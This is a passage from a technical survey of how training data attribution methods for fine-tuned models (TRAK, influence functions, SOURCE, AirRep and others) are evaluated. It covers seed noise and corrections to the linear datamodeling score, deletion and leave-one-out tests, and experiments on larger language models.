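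The task matters as well. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. Two runs gave the same answer on 98% of SST-2 test examples and 97% of QNLI test examples, but on only 72% for the SuperGLUE version of RTE. Accuracy on that version averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 18 points, which suggests that some runs failed to learn the task at all. The study compared answers rather than margins and used a larger model than BERT-base, but its results are a good reason not to assume that QNLI's ratio of 0.19 also holds for RTE.

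The ratio of seed-noise variance to the variance of the expected output also depends on $\alpha$, the fraction of the training data in each subset. If the effects of training examples add up, the variance of the expected output is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, so it shrinks as the subsets become more alike. If seed noise stays the same, QNLI's ratio would rise from 0.19 at $\alpha=0.5$ to about 0.53 at $\alpha=0.9$ and 4.8 at $\alpha=0.99$. Averaging over five seeds would then preserve 98%, 95% and 71% of the true correlation. A test that removes 1% of the data therefore needs many more seeds than one that removes half.

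Some of the variation between seeds may be an effect of the data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) identifies training examples that greatly change the distribution of a model's outputs without necessarily changing the mean. For example, removing a group of RTE examples could make some runs fail and others do better while the average margin stays the same. The LDS would not reflect this change, even though the failures would matter a lot to someone training a single model.

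### Correcting for the noise with two seeds

Two runs on the same subset have the same expected output, so any difference between them is noise. Vary and colleagues use this to estimate how much noise there is and remove its effect on the correlation:

1. Fine-tune at least two models with different seeds on each subset.
2. Calculate the variance of the outputs within each subset, and average these variances over all subsets to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
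3. Average the outputs for each subset, calculate the variance of these averages across subsets, and subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The remainder estimates $\sigma_F^2$.
4. Divide the covariance between the averaged outputs and the summed attribution scores by $\sigma_G\sigma_F$.

For example, suppose that averages over two seeds have a variance of 0.30 across subsets, and that the variance between seeds within a subset is 0.20. Noise contributes $0.20/2=0.10$ to the 0.30, leaving 0.20 for the signal. Correcting for this noise raises an observed correlation of 0.35 to $0.35\times\sqrt{0.30/0.20}\approx0.43$.

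On a very noisy query, the subtraction can leave a negative variance, and the algorithm then returns zero. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues also kept the corrected variance from falling below a quarter of the observed variance. This prevents extreme corrections but leaves some attenuation when $\lambda/R$ is greater than 3.

The correction matters more as the budget grows. With $N$ runs in total and $R$ seeds per subset, there are $N/R$ subsets. Without the correction, the typical error in the estimated correlation has a bound of order

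$$\sqrt{\frac{R}{N}}+\frac{\lambda}{R}.$$

The first term is the sampling error, which grows with the number of seeds per subset, $R$, because a fixed budget of $N$ runs then covers fewer subsets. The second is the attenuation, which only more seeds can reduce. The bound shrinks fastest when $R$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/3}$, and it then shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$. With the correction, $R$ can stay at two and the bound shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of eight.

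To compare with published results, one may want the score that five seeds would have given, including its attenuation. Vary and colleagues estimate this score by dividing the corrected correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/5}$. Using two seeds per subset, they reached a typical error of about 0.01 with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer runs than ordinary five-seed averaging across all three tasks, and 2.3 to 3.3 times fewer on WikiText-2.

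For QNLI, the savings appear in a chart, with no separate range in the text. A factor of about 2.5 seems likely, because using two seeds instead of five on the same subsets would save that much, and QNLI's seed noise is too small to add much error. The test would then need 200 runs, or about 1,760 minutes. Even with a 5.2-fold saving, it would take about 850 minutes, compared with 640 for TRAK.

Vary and colleagues have also published the outputs of their retrained models. The QNLI collection covers 400 subsets with 20 seeds each. At 8.8 minutes per run, reproducing these 8,000 runs on one A100 would take about 49 days. Anyone who computes attribution scores for the same 50,000 training pairs and the same training recipe can test them against these outputs without retraining any models.

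### Noise in the attribution scores

*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes. This noise lowers the LDS, as seed noise in the outputs does. Removing the output noise gives a fairer view of the method, because that noise comes from the test. Noise in the attribution scores should still count against a method that uses only a few models, since anyone who runs it with one model will get those noisy scores.

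The formula given earlier for averaging over models predicts how much a larger ensemble would help, provided that one knows $c$, the ratio of model-specific to shared variance in the summed scores. One can estimate $c$ by summing two models' attribution scores over every subset and subtracting one model's sums from the other's. The shared part cancels, and half the variance of the differences across subsets estimates the model-specific variance. This step needs no outputs from retrained models. If the starting ensemble has $K$ models instead of one, the $1+c$ in the formula becomes $1+c/K$. With $c=1$, going from two models to ten should raise the correlation by 17%.

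Forecasts from two sets of scores were as accurate on CIFAR-10 as on QNLI, and within 0.005 of the measured LDS on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK with one model per set, whose scores were so noisy on CIFAR-10 that Vary and colleagues used five sets. The forecast is for a typical ensemble, so a particular set of ten models may do slightly better or worse, and testing it on more subsets would not remove this difference.

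An attribution method can have low noise and still be inaccurate. In a digit experiment with varying initial weights, Nguyen and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.33 for the true leave-one-out effects. They describe the method as overconfident because its estimates were consistent even though the true effects were mostly noise.

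### Too few subsets

Even with perfect outputs, Spearman's correlation from a finite sample is too close to zero on average. The size of the bias depends on a second rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of subsets that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With $m$ subsets and no ties, the expected error is

$$\frac{3(\tau-\rho^{s})}{m+1},$$

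where $\rho^{s}$ is the Spearman correlation over unlimited subsets. For modest correlations between normally distributed variables, $\tau$ is about two thirds of $\rho^{s}$, so the bias is close to $-\rho^{s}/(m+1)$. That is about 9% of the score with ten subsets and 1% with 100.

Vary and colleagues remove the bias with a formula that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(m+1)\,\hat\rho^{s}-3\hat\tau}{m-2}.$$

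On CIFAR-10, the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary score from 96, when both were compared with a reference score from 300 subsets. With four subsets, the typical error was 3.2% of the score. A few subsets can be enough because averaging over 2,000 queries cancels much of the random error, leaving bias as the main problem.

They tested this correction separately only on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with image networks trained from scratch, and the savings may be smaller on QNLI. With 100 subsets, TRAK's QNLI score has a bias of about 0.004 and a confidence interval of ±0.010. For TracIn, the bias is about 0.001 and the interval is ±0.029. Sampling error is evidently the larger problem on QNLI, possibly because errors are more alike across its queries, so averaging over queries cancels less of them. Only using more subsets can reduce this sampling error.

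The corrections for seed and attribution noise apply to the ordinary Pearson correlation, $\rho^{p}$, while the LDS uses Spearman's. Vary and colleagues convert between them with

$$\rho^{s}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho^{p}}{2},$$

which is exact if the summed scores and the outputs have a joint normal distribution. Real data fit this assumption imperfectly. On CIFAR-10, the outputs had too many extreme values, but averaging over more seeds brought them closer to normal. On QNLI, averaging did not remove the departures, which suggests that they come from the effects of the data or from the attribution scores. On WikiText-2, averaging made them worse.

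The conversion still worked well. Across 220 combinations of task, method, ensemble size and number of seeds, the average Spearman score was within 0.006 of the value expected under a normal distribution. In a separate check, the conversion added an error of at most 0.0014 on QNLI and CIFAR-10 and 0.004 on WikiText-2. The normality assumption therefore matters little for average scores, though the conversion could be less accurate for an individual query.

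### What makes two scores comparable?

The same method can score higher in one paper than in another because it was tested with more seeds. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues used five seeds per subset and Bae and colleagues used 20. If their networks were equally noisy, a method with a noise-free correlation of 0.40 would score about 0.31 with five seeds and 0.37 with 20. Readers can correct for this if a paper reports the number of seeds and the noise-to-signal ratio, and they can check the ratio if the paper also publishes the output of every run.

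Papers also need to state how they assigned the seeds. For WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues used the same 20 seeds on every subset. A seed that raises the output equally on all subsets then doesn't change the subsets' order, so Vary and colleagues removed such shifts before estimating the noise. MAGIC's tests differ in using a single fixed seed.

On the attribution side, the important number is the total number of models trained. Vary and colleagues count a TRAK calculation based on several models as one ensemble member, so "five members" can mean five models or 50. The score also depends on the number of subsets, the subset ratio, the model output, the type of correlation, any corrections, and details of the training recipe, such as whether BERT's tanh function is removed.

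When these settings match, separate experiments can agree closely. On WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues reproduced an earlier test of EK-FAC influence functions with ten models and five seeds per subset. Their LDS was 0.464, compared with 0.468 ± 0.015 in the original.

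## Do other tests rank the methods the same way?

The rankings from other tests only partly match those from the linear datamodeling score (LDS). On fine-tuned BERT, SOURCE came first on both the LDS and a test that deletes the top-scoring examples and retrains. Leave-one-out tests often can't separate the methods, because random variation between seeds hides the effect of removing a single example. Gradient dot products beat influence functions in a test that trains a finished model a little further instead of retraining from the pretrained weights, although influence functions usually do better on the LDS.

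### Removing one example

The leave-one-out test is an extreme case of the LDS. If $\alpha = 1-1/n$, each subset omits one example, and its summed score is

$$g_\tau(z, S\setminus\{z_i\}) = \sum_{j}\tau(z,S)_j - \tau(z,S)_i .$$

The expected output on the subset that omits only $z_i$ is $F(S)$ minus the leave-one-out effect of $z_i$. The total score and $F(S)$ are the same for every subset, so the LDS becomes the rank correlation between the scores of the omitted examples and their leave-one-out effects.

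The methods ranked in much the same order when Bae and colleagues changed the subset ratio, with SOURCE first, but every score dropped sharply when they removed a single example. They attribute the drop to seed noise in the test.

With 50,000 QNLI training pairs and the noise level that Vary and colleagues estimated, averaging five seeds would preserve less than 5% of the true leave-one-out correlation, so even a perfect ranking would score only about 0.05. RTE has about 2,500 pairs, so each one matters more. About 20% of the correlation would remain at the same noise level, though RTE may well be noisier.

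Deng and colleagues tested attribution methods on logistic regression, which has a single best solution and so hardly depends on the random seed, and on a small neural network, which does depend on it. For each, they trained 5,000 models on a set of 5,000 images of handwritten digits, leaving out a different image each time. Every method predicted leave-one-out effects better than chance for logistic regression, but none did for the neural network, although several still had a positive LDS. Because they trained only one network per omitted image, noise alone could explain the failure, so a low leave-one-out correlation is weak evidence against a method.

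Enough matched training runs can recover the effects of single examples. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test on 1,024 text sequences from Wikipedia, with 50 chosen at random for removal before any scores were computed. For each of 50 seeds, the experiment trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen sequences. The 51 models for each seed shared the same initial weights, data order and batches. If the noise in two matched runs has a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a tenth of the variance it would have with independent seeds. LoGRA, an influence-function method that compresses gradients, scored 0.36 on this test, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.38.

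That experiment took 2,550 runs on a very small dataset. The same number of runs on 50,000 QNLI pairs would take about a month on one A100, assuming training on all the data takes twice the 8.8 minutes needed for a random half. Each pair would also have a much smaller effect, so 50 seeds might not be enough.

### Deleting the top of the list

In a subset-removal test, researchers delete the $k$ training examples with the highest scores for a query, retrain the model, and check whether the prediction flips. Removing several examples at once has a larger effect than removing one, and correcting a wrong prediction often means changing several.

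Bae and colleagues ran this test on BERT fine-tuned for RTE. They trained five models on the full dataset and chose 100 test examples that all five classified correctly. For each test example and attribution method, they removed the $k$ top-ranked training examples, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the retrained models misclassified the test example on average. They tried up to six values of $k$, starting with the smallest, and stopped once the test example was misclassified. For each method, they plotted the share of test examples misclassified after removing at most $k$ training examples.

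SOURCE identified the examples behind a prediction better than the other methods, on RTE and on three image tasks. The charts have no printed values, so it is hard to say how large its lead was on RTE. Bae and colleagues report a larger advantage on a two-stage image task, where influence functions and TRAK cannot separate the stages.

Three seeds can be enough because the test deletes many examples at once. On QNLI, the noise in a single run is nearly 50 times a typical example's effect. If effects add up, deleting 100 examples that each have three times the typical effect would change the expected margin by about six times that noise.

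The test still needs many runs, because each method selects different examples to delete. Six values of $k$, 100 queries and three seeds require up to 1,800 runs per method, whereas the usual 500 runs for the LDS can be reused for every method. RTE is small enough to make 1,800 runs practical, but on 50,000 QNLI pairs they would take about 22 days per method on one A100.

Subset removal depends on the top of the ranking, while the LDS depends on all the scores. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 training examples each raise a query's margin by 0.02. Of the rest, half raise it by 0.002 and half lower it by 0.002. Two hypothetical methods each capture only some of these effects and give the remaining examples a score of zero.

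| What the method knows | LDS | Fall in margin after deleting its top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 50 strong examples | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| Only the 49,950 weak examples | 0.95 | 0.1 |

If the query's margin were 0.5, deleting the strong examples would flip the prediction, but deleting the other method's top 50 would not. The weak examples dominate the LDS because there are so many of them. A method can therefore score well on the LDS and still produce a poor list of the most influential examples.

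Real methods may not differ this much, but Bae and colleagues found one possible disagreement between the tests on CIFAR-10. With ten training runs per method, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. It still beat the other methods on CIFAR-10 in the removal test. The number of runs, rather than a difference between the tests, may explain this, because SOURCE also had the highest LDS on CIFAR-10 when each method used a single run.

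Some predictions flip by chance. Suppose a query has a 10% chance of being misclassified in any run, regardless of which training examples are removed. It would pass the initial five-seed check 59% of the time. If a flip requires at least two of three models to be wrong, the query would then flip for at least one of the six values of $k$ about 16% of the time. Bae and colleagues therefore included a baseline that removes random training examples with the query's label.

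That baseline also controls for the balance of labels. If RTE's 2,500 pairs were evenly split, deleting 300 with one label would leave that label with 43% of the remaining data. The classifier would probably shift towards the other label whatever those 300 pairs contained, so a method could do well by favouring examples with the query's label. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) adapts the RTE experiment, using 50 queries, and prevents this by letting every method choose only from examples with the query's label.

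### Earlier deletion tests on text classifiers

Deletion tests on fine-tuned classifiers are older than the LDS. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, fine-tuned transformers to detect toxic comments, sort news articles by topic, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Instead of counting flips, they measured the average change in the model's output for the correct class,

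$$\mathrm{DEL}(z,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(z;\theta(S\setminus T_k))-f(z;\theta(S))\big],$$

where $T_k$ contains the $k$ examples to delete and the expectation is over retraining runs. Averaging over several values of $k$ gives one number for each method.

Yeh and colleagues ran the test in both directions. Deleting the examples with the highest scores should lower the output, and deleting those with the most negative scores should raise it. The second deletion tests whether the examples with negative scores are harmful, which the LDS cannot do.

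Most attribution methods at the time used only the last layer of a large network. Yeh and colleagues argue that this layer contains features shared by many examples, so individual examples get large scores of opposite signs that mostly cancel. They proposed TracIn-WE, which applies TracIn to the network's first layer, the word embeddings. They report that it did 4 to 10 times better than existing methods in deletion tests on the three tasks.

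They compared layers directly on a small convolutional network trained on news articles.

| Layers used for TracIn scores | Change after deleting positive examples | Change after deleting negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Last | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Deleting examples rated harmful using last-layer scores made the output worse. Using all the layers worked almost as well as using the first layer, so the main problem was relying on the last layer alone.

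The LDS results on QNLI also show that the last layer is a poor choice. They don't show whether word embeddings are the best choice, because Bae and colleagues left the embedding layers out of their influence functions and neither paper reports an LDS for TracIn-WE.

### Training a finished model further

All these tests retrain the model, which is often impossible for someone who has only a finished classifier and its fine-tuning data. Wei and colleagues argue that such a user should also ask how much the model's output would change if training continued with or without a given example. The user can measure this sensitivity from the final parameters. Retraining measures how much the example contributed during the original training, which the final parameters don't preserve enough information to recover.

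The test starts two training runs from the finished model, one on the full dataset and the other without $z_i$. Both use the same seed $\xi$, which sets the order of the data. Averaging over seeds gives the reference score

$$a_i(z)=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(z;\theta'_\xi(S))-f(z;\theta'_\xi(S\setminus\{z_i\}))\big],$$

where $\theta'_\xi$ are the parameters after further training. The run on the full dataset is necessary because a model that has not converged keeps changing even when its data stay the same. Without that comparison, as Bae and colleagues warn about earlier tests of this kind, the score may reflect the additional training instead of the missing example.

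Gradient methods are natural approximations to this reference because brief training moves the parameters only slightly. Wei and colleagues show that a first-order approximation of further training gives the gradient dot product, and that adding curvature gives a damped influence function.

The test used a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 for 19 epochs, which had reached 92.9% validation accuracy. Each run continued training for up to one more epoch at a tenth of the learning rate, leaving out one of 50 randomly chosen training examples, with 100 seeds per example. The measured outcome was the loss on 100 validation sentences. The 5,000 runs took about 12 minutes each, or 1,000 GPU-hours in total.

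To reduce the noise, the researchers subtracted a small multiple of an example's loss from every batch instead of removing the example from its batch. They also compared each leave-one-out run with the average of all 50, because comparing it with the run on the full dataset left a bias that varied during training.

For each validation sentence, the study calculated the cosine similarity between each method's 50 scores and the 50 reference scores. Gradient dot products and DataInf matched the reference best, and EK-FAC influence functions came third. Across the study's datasets, first-order methods generally did best at the start and got worse as training went on. Influence functions were steadier but never reached the same peak. TRAK did poorly, although it had to use a single model instead of its usual ensemble.

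The reversal makes sense because curvature has little effect in a short training run. In the two-parameter model from the discussion of influence functions, example A acts along a direction with curvature 10 and example B along one with curvature 0.1. If training continues by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, the two examples' effects on the query change as follows:

| Steps of further training | Effect of A | Effect of B |
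|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 6.3 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 10 |

After one step, the effects have the same 2 to 1 ratio as the dot products. With unlimited training, they equal the undamped influence scores, and B has 50 times the effect of A. The best method therefore depends on how long training continues. In the SST-2 experiment, training continues for one pass at a tenth of the original learning rate. Assuming constant rates, this is only about 0.5% of the original training, measured by learning rate times number of steps. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training is appropriate.

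Even the best methods matched the reference poorly on SST-2. Most of the 50 training examples had almost no effect, while the same two phrases, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" (labeled negative) and "a fresh infusion" (labeled positive), had the largest effects on nearly every validation sentence. Cosine similarity gives large values the most weight, so a method's result depends heavily on how accurately it scores those two.

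After 19 passes over the training data, BERT probably fits most of its training sentences so well that training on them again barely changes it, even though some may have mattered a great deal earlier. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity is hard to measure for such examples. This limits what we can learn from the test about where a prediction came from.

Wei and colleagues found that, on two small regression datasets, gradient-based scores approximated the effects of further training but had almost no correlation with the effects of leave-one-out retraining. Variation between random seeds may partly explain the difference.

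### Finding wrong labels and selecting data

Researchers also judge attribution methods by how useful they are in practice. To test whether a method can detect mislabelled examples, they flip some training labels, train a model, and use the method to score each example's influence on itself. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

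A method can pass this test without knowing how one example affects another. With the loss as the output, the gradient dot product of a training example with itself is

$$\lVert\nabla L(z_i;\theta)\rVert^2=(1-p_i)^2\,\lVert\nabla f(z_i;\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ on the right is the margin. If two examples have margin gradients of the same length, one whose given label has a probability of 5% scores about 9,000 times as high as one at 99%. Sorting the examples by their loss would produce much the same list. Attribution scores for other queries could be entirely wrong without affecting the result.

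Deng and colleagues found that some methods beat chance on neural networks in either LDS or detecting mislabelled examples, but not both. Cosine similarity between gradients had a better-than-chance LDS but could not detect mislabelled examples, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1. Arnoldi influence functions detected mislabelled examples better than chance, but their LDS was no better than chance. TRAK did best on both tests. These were mostly image models, so the ranking may not hold for BERT.

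Wei and colleagues also used mislabelled examples to check the further-training reference itself. They flipped the labels of 20% of the SST-2 examples they were testing, and one pass of further training separated the flipped examples from the rest with an AUC of 0.995. On two tabular datasets, the AUCs were only 0.76 and 0.63. The SST-2 result supports using further training to find bad labels, but it doesn't change how well the approximations match the reference on that task.

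Data selection is an even less direct test. It typically sums each training example's scores over a whole evaluation set, so errors specific to one query can cancel out. In an experiment with GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues kept the 60% of training examples with the highest TRAK scores. Scores computed before fine-tuning selected data about as well as scores computed afterwards, and both did better than random selection. Using the earlier scores can save compute, but general differences in text quality could account for much of the improvement over random selection. Deng and colleagues left data selection out of their benchmark because they consider it problematic.

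Bae and colleagues note that TracIn has worked well for finding mislabelled examples and choosing fine-tuning data, although its scores have no clear connection to the effects of retraining. They are unsure whether predicting those effects more accurately would improve results on such tasks.

### Choosing a test for a particular use

Subset removal is the test closest to debugging a single prediction, and a user can apply it directly to that query. On QNLI, ten training runs without the suspected examples and ten on the full dataset would take about six hours on one A100. If the average margin changes clearly, the removed examples mattered as a group, but the result doesn't show which of them were responsible.

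The right test for data removal depends on what will be removed. The LDS can compare methods when the removals resemble its random subsets. If examples will be removed because they seem harmful, the test should delete them and check whether the model improves, like the one Yeh and colleagues used. If the user needs to know how much performance will change, the test must also measure the size of the prediction error. Heidari and colleagues use root-mean-square error for the effects of removals, and they separately test whether a method selects a good subset by retraining on that subset.

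Further training is the most practical reference for auditing a released model when the auditor has the fine-tuning data but not the original training procedure. It can show that the model is still sensitive to an example, but not that the example caused a particular error during the original training. To test that, the developer would have to repeat the original run with the same seed but without the example.

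## Do the findings hold for larger fine-tuned language models?

The findings partly hold for larger models. On GPT-2, a text generator about the size of BERT, attribution methods rank in much the same order as they do on classifiers. For models with billions of parameters, only a few experiments compare attribution scores with retraining, and one of them reverses part of that order. Most tests at this scale use other measures, such as whether a method finds the documents that state a fact.

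### From one answer to many tokens

A classifier gives one answer, so one margin can describe its prediction. A generative model predicts a text token by token, and researchers usually measure its average loss over the tokens,

$$f(z;\theta) = -\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is token $t$ and $x_{<t}$ are the tokens before it.

The average loss over all the words in an output can hide whether an attribution method finds the source of a fact. If a model writes "She was born in Warsaw", only "Warsaw" states the fact, and the other four words are common phrasing. A method could predict changes in the average loss well just by finding texts from which the model learned the phrasing.

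Retraining also takes much more memory and time. Full fine-tuning with Adam at 32-bit precision uses 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which is 1.8 gigabytes for BERT and 112 gigabytes for a model with seven billion parameters, more than one A100 has. If computing time grows in proportion to model size, the 500 QNLI runs that took about three days for BERT would take more than six months for the larger model.

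Researchers therefore often tune large models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. LoRA cuts most of the optimiser's memory use but saves proportionally less training time, because every training text still passes through the whole network. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to scale the linear datamodeling score (LDS) much further, and they test attribution methods on practical tasks instead.

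### GPT-2 on Wikipedia text

Quirke and colleagues ran the experiments that most closely match the classifier experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used 400 retrained models to test four methods on 50 queries.

| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
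| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

SOURCE, which approximates the whole training run, beat influence functions computed at the end of training, as it did on the three GLUE tasks.

TrackStar is an influence function that Tyler Chang and colleagues designed for tracing facts in pretraining data. It rescales a gradient $g$ entry by entry using Adam's running average of squared gradients, $v$, then compresses it with a random matrix $P$. A matrix $R$, built from the compressed gradients of both training texts and queries, corrects for curvature:

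$$\tilde g = R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v}} .$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the query's $\tilde g$ and the training text's. Quirke and colleagues consider the score's low LDS consistent with the compression. Using the cosine may also lower the LDS, because a text with a large gradient moves the model further than one with a small gradient, and dividing by the length of $\tilde g$ discards that difference.

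MAGIC differentiates through one particular training run, so its near-perfect score measures only how well it predicts changes to that run. At the noise level that Vary and colleagues estimated for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, even a perfect prediction of the average output would correlate at only about 0.85 with single runs that each used a new seed. MAGIC's score of 0.98 is therefore plausible only if the retrained models use the same seed as the original.

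### Removing one sequence at a time

Liu and colleagues scaled their evaluation to seven billion parameters by using a smaller test, described earlier, that removes one of 50 short texts at a time from a 16-step training run. For each of 64 validation texts, they computed the rank correlation between the 50 texts' scores and the changes in loss from removing each text.

This test compares individual training texts within one run, while the LDS compares large random subsets averaged over seeds. It needs only 51 runs and doesn't assume that the effects of individual texts can be summed. Keeping the seed fixed makes the small effect of one text visible, but Lee and colleagues' experiments with MAGIC suggest that the ranking may not hold for another seed.

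| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all gradient entries | 0.85 | out of memory | out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.83 | out of memory | out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.77 | 0.28 | out of disk space |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

On GPT-2, the methods that follow the training run performed best, and SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar ranked in the same order as in the LDS test. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SOURCE fell below both EK-FAC and TrackStar. AdamW-influence, which tracks the optimiser's running averages from step to step, remained well ahead, so following the run still helped when the method represented the optimiser closely.

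It is unclear how far to trust SOURCE's reversal. With 50 texts, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Averaging over 64 queries removes only part of this noise, because all the queries share the same 50 texts and the same run.

MAGIC reaches a correlation of 0.83. Because it computes the derivative exactly, the remaining error must come from treating the deletion of a whole text as a small change, or from rounding errors in very small loss differences.

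### Learning to predict retraining

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an LDS test on models tuned to follow instructions. Their method, AirRep, scores texts with a small encoder network that turns each text into a vector of 384 numbers and is trained to predict the results of retraining.

To create the training data, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples and recorded each model's loss on held-out texts. For a given query and two subsets, AirRep learns to give a higher score to the subset that led to the lower loss. It ignores pairs with nearly equal losses, since the seed may have decided their order. If $e(x)$ is the encoder's vector for query $x$, the score of a subset $S'$ is

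$$g(x,S')=e(x)^\top\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S'}\alpha_i\,e(z_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp|e(x)^\top e(z_i)|}{\sum_{j:\,z_j\in S'}\exp|e(x)^\top e(z_j)|}.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ emphasise the examples most related to the query. Each weight depends on the rest of the subset, so AirRep's scores are not additive. AirRep is effectively a datamodel that takes the texts as input. Once trained, its encoder can score texts that were not in its training data, without the refitting that an ordinary datamodel needs for every new query.

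The test used 100 new subsets from each of four datasets and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B once on each subset. In the table, LoGRA is an influence function computed on compressed gradients, and LESS compares LoRA gradients after adjusting them for Adam.

| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| LoGRA | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
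| LESS | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| TracIn | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| AirRep's encoder before training | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Last-layer similarity | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

AirRep's lead is large on Alpaca and SafeRLHF but tiny on FLAN and Tulu. On SafeRLHF, even the untrained encoder matches LoGRA. That dataset contains both safe and unsafe responses, and the mix of the two in a subset may largely determine the loss. Any method that distinguishes safe from unsafe text could exploit this.

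Most of the lead also depends on the weights $\alpha_i$. A version of AirRep that averages the vectors instead scored 0.20, barely above LoGRA's 0.18. When Sun and colleagues added similar weights to LoGRA, it improved only marginally. AirRep's advantage therefore seems to come more from learning how examples combine than from scoring individual examples better.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the AirRep encoder, trained only on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, could predict the results of retraining Qwen2.5 models with up to seven billion parameters. On FLAN, it did about as well as the best gradient-based methods, judging by a chart without printed values.

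A small model works as a proxy for a large one if data that lower the small model's loss also lower the large model's. These models all belong to one family, so the result may not extend to a proxy with a different architecture or different pretraining data. A small proxy also can't reveal an effect that appears only in larger models.

Including the time to train its encoder, AirRep took as long as a version of LoGRA that stores a similar amount per example when the dataset had about 475,000 examples. AirRep was faster on larger datasets.

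### Tasks in place of retraining

Jiao and colleagues test whether attribution methods find training texts with a known property. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. A harder version added safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe conversations in style. In another task, the methods had to find texts that support a fact. They changed names in those texts, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that matching words alone would not be enough.

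The results below are for Llama-3.2-1B. The scores for unsafe texts are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would get about 0.01.

| Method | Unsafe texts | Unsafe texts, with refusals added | Supporting texts found in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer similarity | 0.76 | 0.60 | 55% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.69 | 0.51 | 58% |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 | 57% |
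| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.61 | 0.33 | 49% |
| DataInf | 0.55 | 0.30 | 48% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.55 | 0.30 | 47% |

Last-layer similarity scores at or near the top here, although it was almost useless for predicting the results of retraining in Sun and colleagues' test. A method can do well on these tasks by recognising what a text contains. WildGuard, a safety classifier that uses no information about how the model was trained, scored 0.83 on the unsafe texts and 0.82 with refusals added, better than every attribution method in the table.

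A text can state a fact without having taught it to the model. In the fact-tracing experiment by Park and colleagues, removing the texts labelled as stating a fact reduced the model's performance less than removing the texts with the highest TRAK scores. High recall on labelled texts is therefore weak evidence that a method measures influence.

Jiao and colleagues did retrain models to test data selection. They used each method to choose training data for Llama 3 8B, tuned the model with LoRA, and tested it on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The model scored 58.4% with data chosen by gradient cosine and 60.0% with data chosen by LESS, compared with an average of 60.2% for three random selections. With data chosen by a weighted form of representation similarity, it scored 62.4%. On two other benchmarks, neither gradient method beat the random average.

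Another feasible test is to delete the highest-ranked training examples and retrain the model. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, measure influence by how the losses of two examples vary together across many slightly perturbed models. They computed the LDS only on CIFAR-10. For LoRA-tuned models with seven and eight billion parameters, they used the deletion test and measured how many questions the retrained models newly got wrong.

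DAUNCE did better than LoGRA on mathematics problems. On instruction following, the two differed clearly only after more than 5,000 of the 20,000 examples were removed. A difference that appears only after removing over a quarter of the data is weak evidence about whether the first ten examples on a method's list are the right ones.

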